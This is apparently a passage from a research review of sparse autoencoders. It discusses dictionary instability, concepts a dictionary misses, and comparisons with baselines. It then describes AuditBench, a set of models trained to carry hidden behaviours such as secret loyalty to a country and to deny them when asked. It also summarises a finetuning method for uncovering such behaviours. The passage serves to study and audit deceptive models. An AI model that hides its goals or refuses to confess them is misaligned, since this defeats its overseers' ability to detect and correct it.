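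How much this instability matters depends on the claim. A hypothesis about headlines that holds up on new data is useful even if another dictionary would not have led to it. The instability matters more if someone treats the latents as the model's own units of thought, because a different random start might have produced a different account of the same computation. Training several dictionaries and looking for latents that recur would help, but it multiplies the compute needed.

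A concept may also be missing from the dictionary. Researchers who start from a known concept can notice that no latent detects it well, but those looking for unknown concepts get no such warning, because a list of latents doesn't show what is missing from it. One partial check is to predict engagement from the original activations and again from the latents. If the activations predict it much better, the dictionary has probably lost something that matters, but this check doesn't show what.

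Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider steering and other uses of known concepts more important than discovering new ones. They also accept that sparse autoencoders may prove useful for known concepts, so they do not intend their distinction as a strict rule.

### Comparisons with other ways to discover things

Discovery methods need baselines as much as detectors do. Movva's study included several baselines, but a sparse autoencoder's advantage over other methods may not extend to other tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple baselines did about as well as a sparse autoencoder at finding accidental correlations and faulty labels in datasets.

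Safety audits are a harder test of discovery, because the auditor doesn't know what is wrong with the model, or whether anything is. *Position* lists auditing among the promising uses of sparse autoencoders. The misalignment study on GPT-4o only partly supports this, because the researchers already knew what the bad behaviour was and had a copy of the model from before the behaviour appeared.

*AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models for testing audit tools. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country, and does not disclose it when asked. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools, and its success rate with each set measures how useful that set is. White-box tools, which examine the model's internals as sparse autoencoders do, sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, which use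 only the model's inputs and outputs. The most effective black-box tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation.

How a model had learned its behaviour also greatly affected how hard it was to audit. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, and additional training against confessing made audits even harder. A tool's success on one kind of model may therefore be poor evidence that it will succeed on another.

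These results compare black-box tools with white-box tools in general, so they don't settle how much a sparse autoencoder can add. An auditor could still use one to identify a possible behaviour that nobody had thought to ask about, then test for it with prompts.

Another approach changes the model slightly instead of interpreting its activations. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that finetuning a limited number of parameters on a small, fixed set of prompts and completions can reveal hidden behaviours. The auditor doesn't need to know what triggers a behaviour or have finetuning data that closely resemble it. So far the evidence comes from controlled settings. The paper calls for comparisons with other auditing methods, and AuditBench's models would be well suited to a comparison with a sparse autoencoder.
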